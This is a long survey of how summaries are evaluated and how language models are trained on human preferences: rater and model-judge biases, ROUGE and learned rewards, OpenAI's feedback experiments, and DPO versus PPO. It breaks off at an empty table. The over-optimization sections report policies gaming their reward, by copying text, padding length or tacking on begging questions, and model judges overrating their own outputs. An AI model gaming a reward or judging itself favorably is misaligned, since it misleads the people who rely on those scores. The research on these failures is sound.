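Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) concluded in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* that most conventional summarization research was no longer necessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on single news articles, sets of articles, dialogue, program code, and English news summarized in Chinese. For each task, they used 50 texts published after the models' training data ended, and two graduate students chose the better summary in every possible pair. The students preferred the language models' summaries to the human ones on all five tasks.

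The human summaries had been written for other purposes. The news references came from the same kinds of sources as the older datasets, including the Daily Mail's website. For the Chinese references, a student had corrected Google translations of English ones. Pu and colleagues also counted 43 hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. But 108 of the 151 were in summaries of code and sets of articles, where most of the unsupported content came from outside the source and may have been true.

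Liu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). Crowd workers read a source and six summaries, five written by models and one by a person, without knowing that any was human. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence.

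| | Zhang and colleagues | Pu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Short news articles | News, dialogue, code | Novels, research papers, talks, news, EU law |
| Human summaries | New, by freelancers | Mostly taken from websites and existing datasets' sources | Dataset references, plus 120 new ones |
| Question | Which is better? Which has more facts? | Which is better? | Four scores, then a ranking |
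| Raters | Six, on the same 100 pairs | Two per task | Three per text, after a qualifying test |
| Result | Tie | Models preferred | Human summaries preferred |

Better references probably explain part of the conflict, but progress in the models cannot, since it should have helped them in the latest study. Liu and colleagues' datasets include editors' synopses of novels and official summaries of EU laws, which people wrote to be read as summaries. The researchers also had 81 crowd workers write new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. With these new summaries, the human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew on every dataset. On news, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.38 to 0.44 points. Unusually good old references therefore do not explain why the models lost, and if the models had memorized those references, it did not help them enough to win.

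Human summaries also did better against model summaries when the source was longer. Liu and colleagues divided the research papers into three groups by length and had language models score the summaries. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, model summaries were 0.03 points ahead for the shortest papers and 0.13 behind for the longest. CNN/DM articles are much shorter than research papers, so earlier studies that used them gave the models an easier task.

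The models' instructions made less difference. The human summaries' win rate on informativeness was 71 percent with a detailed prompt, 75 percent with a one-sentence prompt, and 66 percent when the models first had to list a text's main claims.

Liu and colleagues put much weight on the rating procedure, arguing that a single overall choice lets fluency hide gaps in content that separate scores reveal. This is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it, because their raters also made an overall judgment and people won that too. Testing the explanation would require giving the same summaries to two groups of raters and asking only one group to score the four qualities before making an overall choice.

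The human ratings also have a weakness. Some of the novels may run to more than 100,000 Chinese characters, and crowd workers probably did not check six summaries against the whole of such a text. Newer models have also appeared since the researchers collected the summaries between March and May 2026. Their results are still better evidence than Pu and colleagues' on whether people could outperform models at that time, because they tested careful human work on demanding material. Pu and colleagues showed that models had overtaken the commonly used references, which is a reason to stop training models to imitate those references but only weak evidence that the task is solved.

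### What a single choice combines

A judge's overall preference between summaries depends on how well each one reads, how much it covers, how long it is and whether it is true. Researchers can estimate how much some of these qualities affect the preference by collecting other judgments of the same texts.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard*, which describes the RoSE benchmark, reports a study in which crowd workers scored 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles. In one condition, the workers saw only the summaries and scored how much they liked them. In the other, they also saw the article and scored how well each summary covered the article's important points. Across the systems, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, even though someone who has not read an article cannot know what its summary leaves out or gets wrong. Either the systems with the most appealing summaries also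 covered the articles best, or the workers who saw the articles still based their scores largely on appeal.

Length was part of the appeal. A system's average summary length correlated with its scores at 0.83 when workers did not have the article and 0.88 when they did. But workers with the article preferred GPT-3 to BART, an older fine-tuned model, even when both systems' summaries averaged 69.5 words. They scored GPT-3 at 3.76 and BART at 3.52, although GPT-3's summaries contained 27 percent of the facts in the references and BART's contained 37 percent. The references were CNN/DM's flawed bullet points, so GPT-3 may have chosen different facts that were just as good. *DecipherPref* (2023) also found that raters favored longer news summaries, but the tendency was less obvious for summaries of Reddit posts. A length bias measured on CNN/DM may therefore overstate the problem on TL;DR.

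Accuracy affects overall scores less than one might expect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

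One reason may be that raters miss errors in confident writing. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the results themselves. Crowd workers missed some factual errors and misstatements of the source in every style, but missed more in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores at 0.68, though good answers may sound more confident. The researchers did not report the effect for summaries alone, and a rater with a short source can check a summary more easily than a how-to guide.

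Suppose raters compare a fluent summary that contains an error with a plain but accurate one. Every rater would reject the fluent summary if they noticed the error, but only a third notice it. The fluent summary then wins two thirds of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to these choices scores it higher. The data would be the same if every rater had noticed the error and two thirds had decided it did not matter. The choices do not show whether raters overlooked the error or accepted it, so a reward model trained only on choices cannot learn the difference.

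Knowing how a text was produced can also change which version readers prefer. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers chose among versions of research abstracts that were written by people, edited by a language model, or generated by one. Among readers who knew how each version was produced, 55 percent chose the edited one. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. Preference studies that reveal the author therefore measure opinions about AI as well as opinions about the text.

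### Model judges

The best-known fault of model judges is position bias, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as favoring a response for its position rather than its quality. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that larger models tended to choose the last summary and smaller ones the first. The bias was stronger when the machine summaries closely resembled the human ones. Position also affects people. In *LLM or Human?*, readers chose the abstract they saw first only 22 percent of the time, less than chance would predict.

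Randomizing the presentation order stops position bias from favoring one system, but it does not recover the information lost when a judge chooses by position. If a judge does this in 30 percent of comparisons and would otherwise prefer system A 70 percent of the time, A's measured win rate is $0.7 \times 70 + 0.3 \times 50 = 64$ percent. The ranking is still correct, but the difference between the systems looks smaller than it is.

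Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, is harder to measure. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes, a model may rate its own text highly because the text really is better. One solution is to compare the judge's scores for its own summaries with other judges' scores for the same summaries. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) did this and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries, while Llama-3.1-70B underrated its own.

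Liu and colleagues also used their five models as judges, leaving out each model's verdict on its own summaries. Human summaries won 70 to 95 percent of these comparisons. With the self-judgments included, the human lead over GPT-5.4 on coherence went from 0.02 points to a deficit of 0.13. Because GPT-5.4 was one of five judges in that average, the 0.15-point shift implies that it rated its own summaries about 0.75 points more favorably than the other four judges did on average.

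Liu and colleagues conclude that self-preference is most visible on coherence and conciseness, because the human lead reversed only on those two qualities. But that lead was already small. For three of the five models, the largest shift was in faithfulness. The human lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26, which implies that Claude rated its own summaries more than a full point higher than the other models did. A developer who uses a model to check its own summaries for errors has more reason to worry about this shift than about a reversal on coherence.

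Excluding self-judgments does not remove the bias if judges favor machine writing in general. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, judges preferred machine summaries to human ones even when a different, smaller model had written them, and the preference was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words. Liu and colleagues' judges preferred the human summaries. The two studies used different judges and material, and Liu and colleagues gave their judges a detailed scoring guide with instructions to ignore familiar style. If those judges still had some preference for machine writing, the human summaries' true lead was larger than reported.

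Researchers usually defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. For each quality, Liu and colleagues' judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 71.5 to 84.2 percent of pairs. But the same rate of agreement can produce different rankings, depending on which pairs the judge and people disagree about. Suppose people prefer system A in 60 of 100 pairs and a judge agrees with them on 80. If the 20 disagreements are spread evenly, people chose A in 12 of them and B in 8, so the judge gives A 56 wins and still ranks it first. If people chose A in all 20, the judge gives A only 40 wins and ranks it second. A judge that favors the style of one training method makes this second kind of error, which the overall rate of agreement does not reveal. Rewording the judge's instructions can also change the win rates, as it did in the paper that introduced DPO.

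Agreement also doesn't show whether the people were right. If crowd workers overlook errors in confident writing, a model judge that misses the same errors will agree with them more often than one that catches them. High agreement is good evidence that a judge can replace a particular group of raters on similar material. To test whether it can identify accurate summaries, researchers need summaries in which they already know where the errors are.

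### Noise, taste and purpose

Raters often agree little better than chance when they compare good summaries. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with freelance writers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 for overall preference and 0.32 when the same people judged which summary contained more facts. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the low agreement. For *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023), the researchers carefully rated the summaries themselves, and their average agreement was 0.044. They disagreed most when both summaries were good.

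Agreement between raters can be low because they have opposing tastes or because they choose at random. If ten of 20 raters always prefer summaries that stay close to the source's wording and the other ten always prefer paraphrase, two raters picked at random agree 47 percent of the time. If all 20 flip coins instead, two of them agree 50 percent of the time. Both groups also give each style about half the wins, so they look almost the same in a table of results. Showing everyone the same pairs again would tell the groups apart, since the raters with fixed tastes would repeat all of their choices and the coin-flippers only about half.

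Few studies report such a test, but there is some evidence that raters have stable tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that their raters differed consistently in whether they favored the model or the writers. One rater, who had also written summaries for the study and paraphrased freely, chose the model's more literal summaries 57 percent of the time over 100 pairs, which is too close to an even split to show much by itself. The RoSE team looked at four raters who had each scored about 20 examples. The scores a rater gave with the article at hand had an average correlation of 0.40 with the same rater's scores without it, but only 0.19 with other raters' scores under the same conditions. This small sample suggests that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people.

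Readers also want different things from a summary because they use it for different purposes. *Information Satisfaction* had 20 people compare 420 pairs of research paper summaries, some tailored to the reader and some generic. Neither automatic metrics nor two model judges predicted their choices well. If the best summary depends on the reader, a judge that looks for the best summary in general cannot predict these choices.

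For RLHF, the remedy for disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If the cause is noise, collecting more labels per pair brings the reward model closer to what people want. If people have different aims, more labels only give a more precise estimate of the average, and the policy still learns to serve the majority. A developer would have to tell the model who the reader is or what the summary is for. Screening raters does not solve this either. Liu and colleagues admitted 167 of 787 candidates, those whose scores tracked an expert's on each of the four qualities, and later dropped anyone who drifted too far from the other raters. Agreement was then high, with an alpha of at least 0.70 on every quality, but the same rules would exclude both careless raters and careful ones who wanted something else from a summary.

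## Training experiments with human feedback on summaries

Before anyone trained a large language model on human choices, experiments with ROUGE had shown that a score can be useful for comparing summaries but a bad target for training.

### Training against ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a neural network on CNN/DM. The first learned to imitate the reference summaries. The second started from the first and used reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward. The third combined the two objectives.

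In the reinforcement learning step, the model writes two summaries of each article $x$. For $\hat y$ it always takes the most probable next word, and for $y^s$ it draws words at random according to their probabilities. The loss is

$$L = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

where $r$ is a summary's ROUGE-L score and $p$ is the probability the model gives to each word of $y^s$. If the random summary scores 0.40 and the other 0.35, the factor in front is -0.05, and reducing the loss makes the random summary more probable. If the scores are the other way round, it becomes less probable. Grammar and meaning count only if they affect ROUGE-L.

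Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-1 by 2.9 points but made the summaries much harder to read. The gain was nearly six times the average improvement that Deutsch and colleagues found in papers on CNN/DM. One summary, of a report on the racing driver Jenson Button, begins normally and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." and "In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

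The mixed version beat imitation on ROUGE and on both human ratings. So ROUGE was usable as a reward as long as something else kept the text close to human writing. The KL penalty served the same purpose in OpenAI's later experiments.

### A reward learned from ratings

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, replaced ROUGE with a reward learned from human ratings. They used existing ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/DM articles, and defined a good summary as one that readers rated highly and placed in the top two for its article. Of the summaries with good ROUGE-2 scores, 41 percent met this definition, compared with 56 percent for the best learned reward, which is computed from the article and the summary, without a reference summary.

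They then retrained the part of an existing system that selects sentences for another part to rephrase. With the learned reward in place of ROUGE, the system's ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, but its average human rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20 on a three-point scale. Readers rated the retrained system's summary higher for 75 percent of the articles and the ROUGE-trained version's higher for 15 percent.

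This evidence comes from three people who read summaries of 20 articles, and the score was 15 to 3 with two ties. A result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck, but 20 articles give only a rough idea of the size of the improvement. Some of it may have come from reducing one crude fault, redundant sentences, which appeared in six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries and only two of the others.

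### The model that learned to copy

In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues tried human feedback on a much larger scale, using a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. For each dataset, labelers from the company Scale AI made 60,000 judgments, each time picking the best of four summaries. They labeled summaries while the policy was training, so they always judged its recent output, and the researchers kept retraining the reward model on the new labels. The researchers trained the main policies on human feedback directly after pretraining on general text, without supervised training on the reference summaries.

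The labelers also did the final evaluation. The table gives the percentage of texts for which a majority of three labelers preferred the feedback policy's summary.

| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 96 | 84 |
| Supervised model | 97 | 80 |
| Supervised model, then feedback | 80 | 74 |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 45 | 40 |

The last row shows that the same labelers judged the model worse at summarizing than a program that copies the opening of the text, though the first row alone would suggest that it was far better than people. The model had learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 percent of the time on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/DM.

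The fine-tuned model was somewhat selective in what it copied. Its summaries began with the post's first three words for 28 percent of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2 percent of posts that opened with a word like "hi" or "so". The original model also skipped such openings, so this doesn't prove that the reward model had learned anything beyond how to score copied text highly.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per model and dataset, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

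| Model | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised, then feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Feedback only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Under the instructions, a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text, but copying was not discouraged, so a policy that copies follows them well. Ziegler and colleagues thought this explained why the policy copied, but not why labelers liked both the policy and lead-3 so much better than summaries by people. They concluded that the labelers had not been judging the quality the researchers had in mind, and had perhaps mainly checked for copying. Because labels arrived continuously, the researchers did not notice the problem in time.

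The agreement figures fit this explanation. On TL;DR, two researchers chose the same summary 61 percent of the time, two labelers 46 percent, and a researcher and a labeler 38 percent. Random guessing would produce 25 percent agreement. If labelers had applied the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed with the researchers more often than with each other, because the researchers were more consistent. Instead, they agreed with each other more often, which suggests that they shared a standard of their own. The margins of error (five points for the 38 percent, two for the 46) leave some possibility that this difference is due to chance.

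The reward model and PPO therefore worked as intended, producing summaries that these labelers would choose. The mistake came earlier, in the labelers' judgments, though even those were not plainly wrong. An accurate extract is arguably better than a fluent summary with an invented fact, and the other models' summaries of Reddit posts were mostly inaccurate.

The same method did not have this problem with simpler goals. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive way. Labelers preferred models trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original in 86 to 88 percent of cases, and 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Collecting labels during training made no difference for the stories but seemed to help with summaries, where it led to win rates of 64 and 65 percent against a policy trained only on labels for the original model's output.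 However, gaps of this size may reflect luck in training, because Ziegler and colleagues could do only a few training runs, and on TL;DR the policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60 percent of comparisons.

One of the story experiments also went wrong because a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural sentences, but it was now trained to get the lowest rating. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only such text, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run.

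### Trained labelers and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the problems with labeling. They collected comparisons in large batches, which gave them time to check the work before training on it. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later they could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on a video call. The researchers measured agreement using a shared pool that supplied 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons, and they dismissed the labelers who did worst.

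For pairs of summaries by one of the supervised models, labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other (77 percent of the time, with a margin of two points, and 73 percent, with a margin of four). These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures, because a guess between two summaries is right half the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, labelers' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 in 2019 to 0.54, while researchers' agreement with each other barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. So the judgments had not become easier, but the labelers had come to judge much as the researchers did.

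Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time, and those of a feedback policy with 6.7 billion parameters about 70 percent of the time. In a separate test with ratings from 1 to 7, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries received a perfect overall score 45 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the Reddit users' summaries and 20 percent for those of the supervised model of the same size. The feedback policies improved on every quality that labelers rated, most of all on coverage of the post's important information.

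Part of the improvement was length. The feedback policies wrote longer summaries, within the limit of 48 tokens, and labelers liked longer summaries. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to the comparisons that in effect has the form

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and estimates how often $A$ would win at the same length. With this adjustment, the larger policy's win rate over the references fell from about 70 to about 65 percent. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

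The correction assumes, doubtfully, that extra length helps every system equally. When the same labelers rated news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.14 points higher for human references and 1.28 points higher for the smaller feedback policy. The correction also treats length as separate from quality, although a longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post. The corrected figure is a reasonable estimate, and most of the improvement remains after the correction.

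Stiennon and colleagues also checked for copying, and neither policy copied much more than the supervised model. In the larger policy's summaries, 46 percent of word pairs matched the post in order, against 49 percent for the supervised model. For the smaller policy it was 53 percent, also against 49 percent.

Better labeling may explain why the copying disappeared, but the 2020 policies also started from a supervised model that already paraphrased. In 2019, only one policy started this way, and it copied whole sentences just 6 percent of the time on TL;DR, even though it learned from labelers who liked copying. The disappearance of copying is therefore weaker evidence for the new labeling procedure than the rise in agreement is.

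### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a policy can be optimized against a learned reward. They trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, using different KL penalties, and labelers compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with over-optimization, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them better. Eventually, the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

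The effects of heavy optimization are easy to see in the summaries. One heavily optimized policy began its summary of a post about a replacement worker who watched Netflix all day with "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of other posts followed nearly the same formula, including the misspellings, and most ended with a plea for help. They still conveyed roughly what each post was about.

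This policy had a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model. Spread over 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 per token, so the policy typically gave each token it wrote about 180 times ($e^{5.2}$) the probability the supervised model would have given it. The two main policies had divergences of 14 and 18, which give factors of about 1.3 and 1.5, so their summaries were never far from text the supervised model might have written. The experiment does not show how far those two policies could have moved from the supervised model before their summaries got worse, because their reward models were newer and were trained on more data.

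The final reward models were good at catching some errors that ROUGE cannot detect. When someone swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97 percent of the time. But it was biased toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary with small edits that made it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

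The smaller reward model had another weakness that may help explain the begging. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, it scored summaries with a pointless "What should I do?" at the end higher than those without it about 66 percent of the time. Most posts in the dataset come from forums where people do ask for advice, so good summaries usually include such a question. The over-optimized policy was trained against an earlier reward model of the same size. If that model had the same bias, adding a request for help would have been an easy way for the policy to raise its score.

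Over-optimization does not require reinforcement learning. In a method called best-of-$N$, the supervised model writes $N$ summaries and a score picks the best. The model itself never changes, but its chosen summaries come from a different distribution, with a KL divergence of

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

from the original, or 1.2 for $N=8$ and 5.2 for $N=512$. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with ROUGE and with three reward models, for $N$ up to 2,048. Quality under ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than under any of the reward models. A better proxy therefore allows more optimization before quality falls, but the 2020 results give no reason to think that it removes the limit.

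### ROUGE on better summaries

ROUGE also became a less useful measure when the summaries improved. Stiennon and colleagues tested several ways of predicting which of two summaries a labeler would prefer. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so differences between models could not make the prediction easier. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Choosing the longer |
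|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 69 | 71 | 58 | 54 |
| 6.7B supervised | 71 | 70 | 57 | 57 |
| 6.7B feedback | 60 | 62 | 50 | 56 |

On summaries from the feedback policy, ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to chance. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on these pairs, probably because the two summaries were closer in quality, and this explains some of the drop. But labelers and the reward model still did better than chance, and choosing the longer summary worked better than ROUGE. A developer who relied on ROUGE could not have measured progress once the method began to work.

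### What produced the improvement

In *on learning to summarize* (2020) and the forum discussion it grew out of, the blogger nostalgebraist made two main objections to the paper. One was that the people who evaluated the final summaries were apparently the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. Those people should prefer a model tuned to their choices over one that wasn't, so the evaluation resembles testing a model on its training data. Ziegler and colleagues had given the same warning about their own results a year earlier, calling this kind of evaluation "perilous".

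Checks by Stiennon and colleagues partly address the concern that the policies learned to exploit habits that only the labelers shared. If they had, researchers should have agreed with the labelers less often, as in 2019. But on the comparisons behind the main result, labelers agreed with researchers as often as with each other, 73 percent of the time. The researchers also included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and reference summaries in most batches. The labelers' preference between the two stayed about the same, so their standards had not drifted noticeably.

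But the researchers had trained these labelers to judge as they did. Agreement between the two groups therefore shows that the policies learned the researchers' idea of a good summary, which was the stated aim. It doesn't show that Reddit users or anyone else would make the same choices. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a more independent test, in which the training was repeated with the open Pythia models, using four random seeds for each size, and GPT-3.5 compared the results with the references. Quality again rose with model size, and the models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 had no part in OpenAI's labeling, so the habits of one group of judges cannot easily explain the pattern, though a model judge may also favor longer summaries, as the labelers did.

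The other objection was that the paper conflated collecting people's judgments of a model's output with using reinforcement learning to raise a score. Researchers can use PPO to maximize any score, and they can use human judgments without PPO. The good results do not show how much each contributed.

The best-of-$N$ experiments use the reward model without any reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues report that when best-of-$N$ and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good. The improvement therefore seems to depend more on the reward model than on PPO. PPO's practical advantage is that it needs to generate only one summary per post, while best-of-$N$ might need hundreds.

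It is still unclear whether comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time. The supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written, and a NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) remarked that such references are usually noisy. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison needed a baseline trained on summaries carefully written by the same trained labelers, but say that it was too expensive.

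Training on summaries by good writers might have been a strong rival to human feedback. In every thousand hours spent on labeling, writers as fast as the freelancers in Zhang and colleagues' study could have written 4,000 to 5,000 careful summaries, and the project used thousands of hours. It is unknown whether that many good examples would have outweighed the far more numerous ordinary ones. The experiment shows that human feedback beat imitation of Reddit users by more than length can explain, but not that it beats imitation of good writers, which is what a developer who can afford either would want to know.

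The improvement over 2019 also has several possible causes. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post credited better labels and larger models, and pointed out that the KL penalty could not explain the improvement because both projects used it. This is plausible, but Stiennon and colleagues changed the labels, the model size, the starting point and details of the training algorithm together. Only an experiment that changed them one at a time could show how much each contributed.

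### Designing the labeling

Hagendorff and Fabi examine the two OpenAI projects as psychologists would examine a study with human participants. They propose that labelers rate accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency. Condensation is included so that summaries earn no credit for length alone. Before starting, each labeler would have to rate at least ten practice summaries to within a point of an expert's rating. Some would be deliberately difficult, such as those that are wordy or merely copy. A few hours of this practice would probably have exposed the 2019 problem before training began.

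Other proposals fit the OpenAI teams' findings less well. Hagendorff and Fabi want ratings on a six-point scale, adjusted afterwards for differences between raters. Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned ratings because scores drifted as the policy changed, and a one-time adjustment would not correct that. Hagendorff and Fabi would also discard the work of labelers whose judgments differ too much from the experts'. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labelers who agreed with them least, the reward model did not become more accurate, and leaving out low-confidence choices made it worse. Their labelers had already been screened, though, and screening may matter more with an untrained crowd.

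OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 95 percent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons first, a figure Hagendorff and Fabi are rightly wary of. Psychologists have long known that people in groups move toward a common answer whether or not it is a better one, so this figure is poor evidence that summaries have a correct ranking that careful people will discover. The researchers' 73 percent agreement when they judged independently is the better guide to how far the task has a right answer.

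Hagendorff and Fabi recommend recruiting new people for the final evaluation, which would directly meet nostalgebraist's first objection, but they would train them the same way as the earlier labelers. The new evaluators would reveal whether a policy had learned the quirks of individual labelers, but they would miss a fault in the instructions because they would have learned it too. Detecting such a fault would require some evaluators who had never seen the instructions.

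The choice of labelers also matters. Of the 21 who answered OpenAI's survey, 43 percent were in their twenties and none was 60 or older. Hagendorff and Fabi expect models trained on the choices of labelers like these to write summaries that leave out information that matters more to older people. They base this prediction on research into how people judge relevance, and neither OpenAI project tested it. A simple test would be to ask older readers to choose between the same pairs of summaries and see whether the reward model predicts their choices as well as it predicts the labelers'.

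## Comparisons of alignment methods on Reddit summaries

OpenAI released the Reddit posts, its labelers' comparisons of summaries and a trained model, so other teams could test new training methods without hiring labelers. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* counts 116,722 posts with summaries and 92,858 comparisons in the public training data, and calls TL;DR one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF methods. The dataset's short texts also make training fast.

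Most of these experiments have the same design. Researchers fine-tune a language model on the Reddit summaries, then train one copy of it with each method, using the same human comparisons of summaries. Each copy summarizes posts it has not seen, and a model judge compares each summary with the one the Reddit user wrote. A method's score is its win rate, the share of posts for which the judge prefers the copy's summary to the user's. If only the method changes, the difference between two win rates estimates its effect.

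### The DPO loss

The method that made this design popular is DPO. It starts from the known solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible summary of post $x$, which is impractical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward:

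$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between two summaries' scores, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both, cancels. Putting the rest into that loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

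Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $y_w$ is the summary the labeler preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. On TL;DR, Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5. Before training, the policy equals the supervised model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes $y_w$ twice as likely and $y_l$ half as likely, the term in parentheses is $0.5 \times \ln 4$, or 0.69. The predicted chance that a person prefers $y_w$ is then two thirds, and the loss falls to 0.41.

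DPO's loss depends only on how the likelihood of the preferred summary $y_w$ changes relative to that of the rejected summary $y_l$, so it falls if $y_w$ becomes half as likely and $y_l$ an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore reduce its loss while moving probability from both summaries to text that no labeler has compared. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports signs of this on TL;DR, where the rewards implied by DPO generally fell during training for both preferred and rejected summaries.

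A PPO policy generates new summaries throughout training, so it gets feedback on its current mistakes and can learn from unlabeled posts. DPO generates no summaries during training and learns only from a fixed set of summary pairs, which for TL;DR came from other models. DPO also needs only the policy and the supervised model, whereas PPO typically keeps three or four models in memory.

### DPO against PPO

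Rafailov and colleagues trained models with DPO and PPO, starting from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat those written by Reddit users about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's did so about 57 percent of the time. Both figures are for a temperature of 0, at which a model always takes the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make word choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

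They also had volunteers and GPT-4 compare summaries directly with those of PPO at temperature 0, using two different prompts for GPT-4. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged which summary better captured the most important points of the post. In the concise prompt, they added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good one is "both precise and concise". The table gives the percentage of comparisons each alternative won against PPO.

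| Alternative to PPO at temperature 0 | People | GPT-4, concise prompt | GPT-4, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
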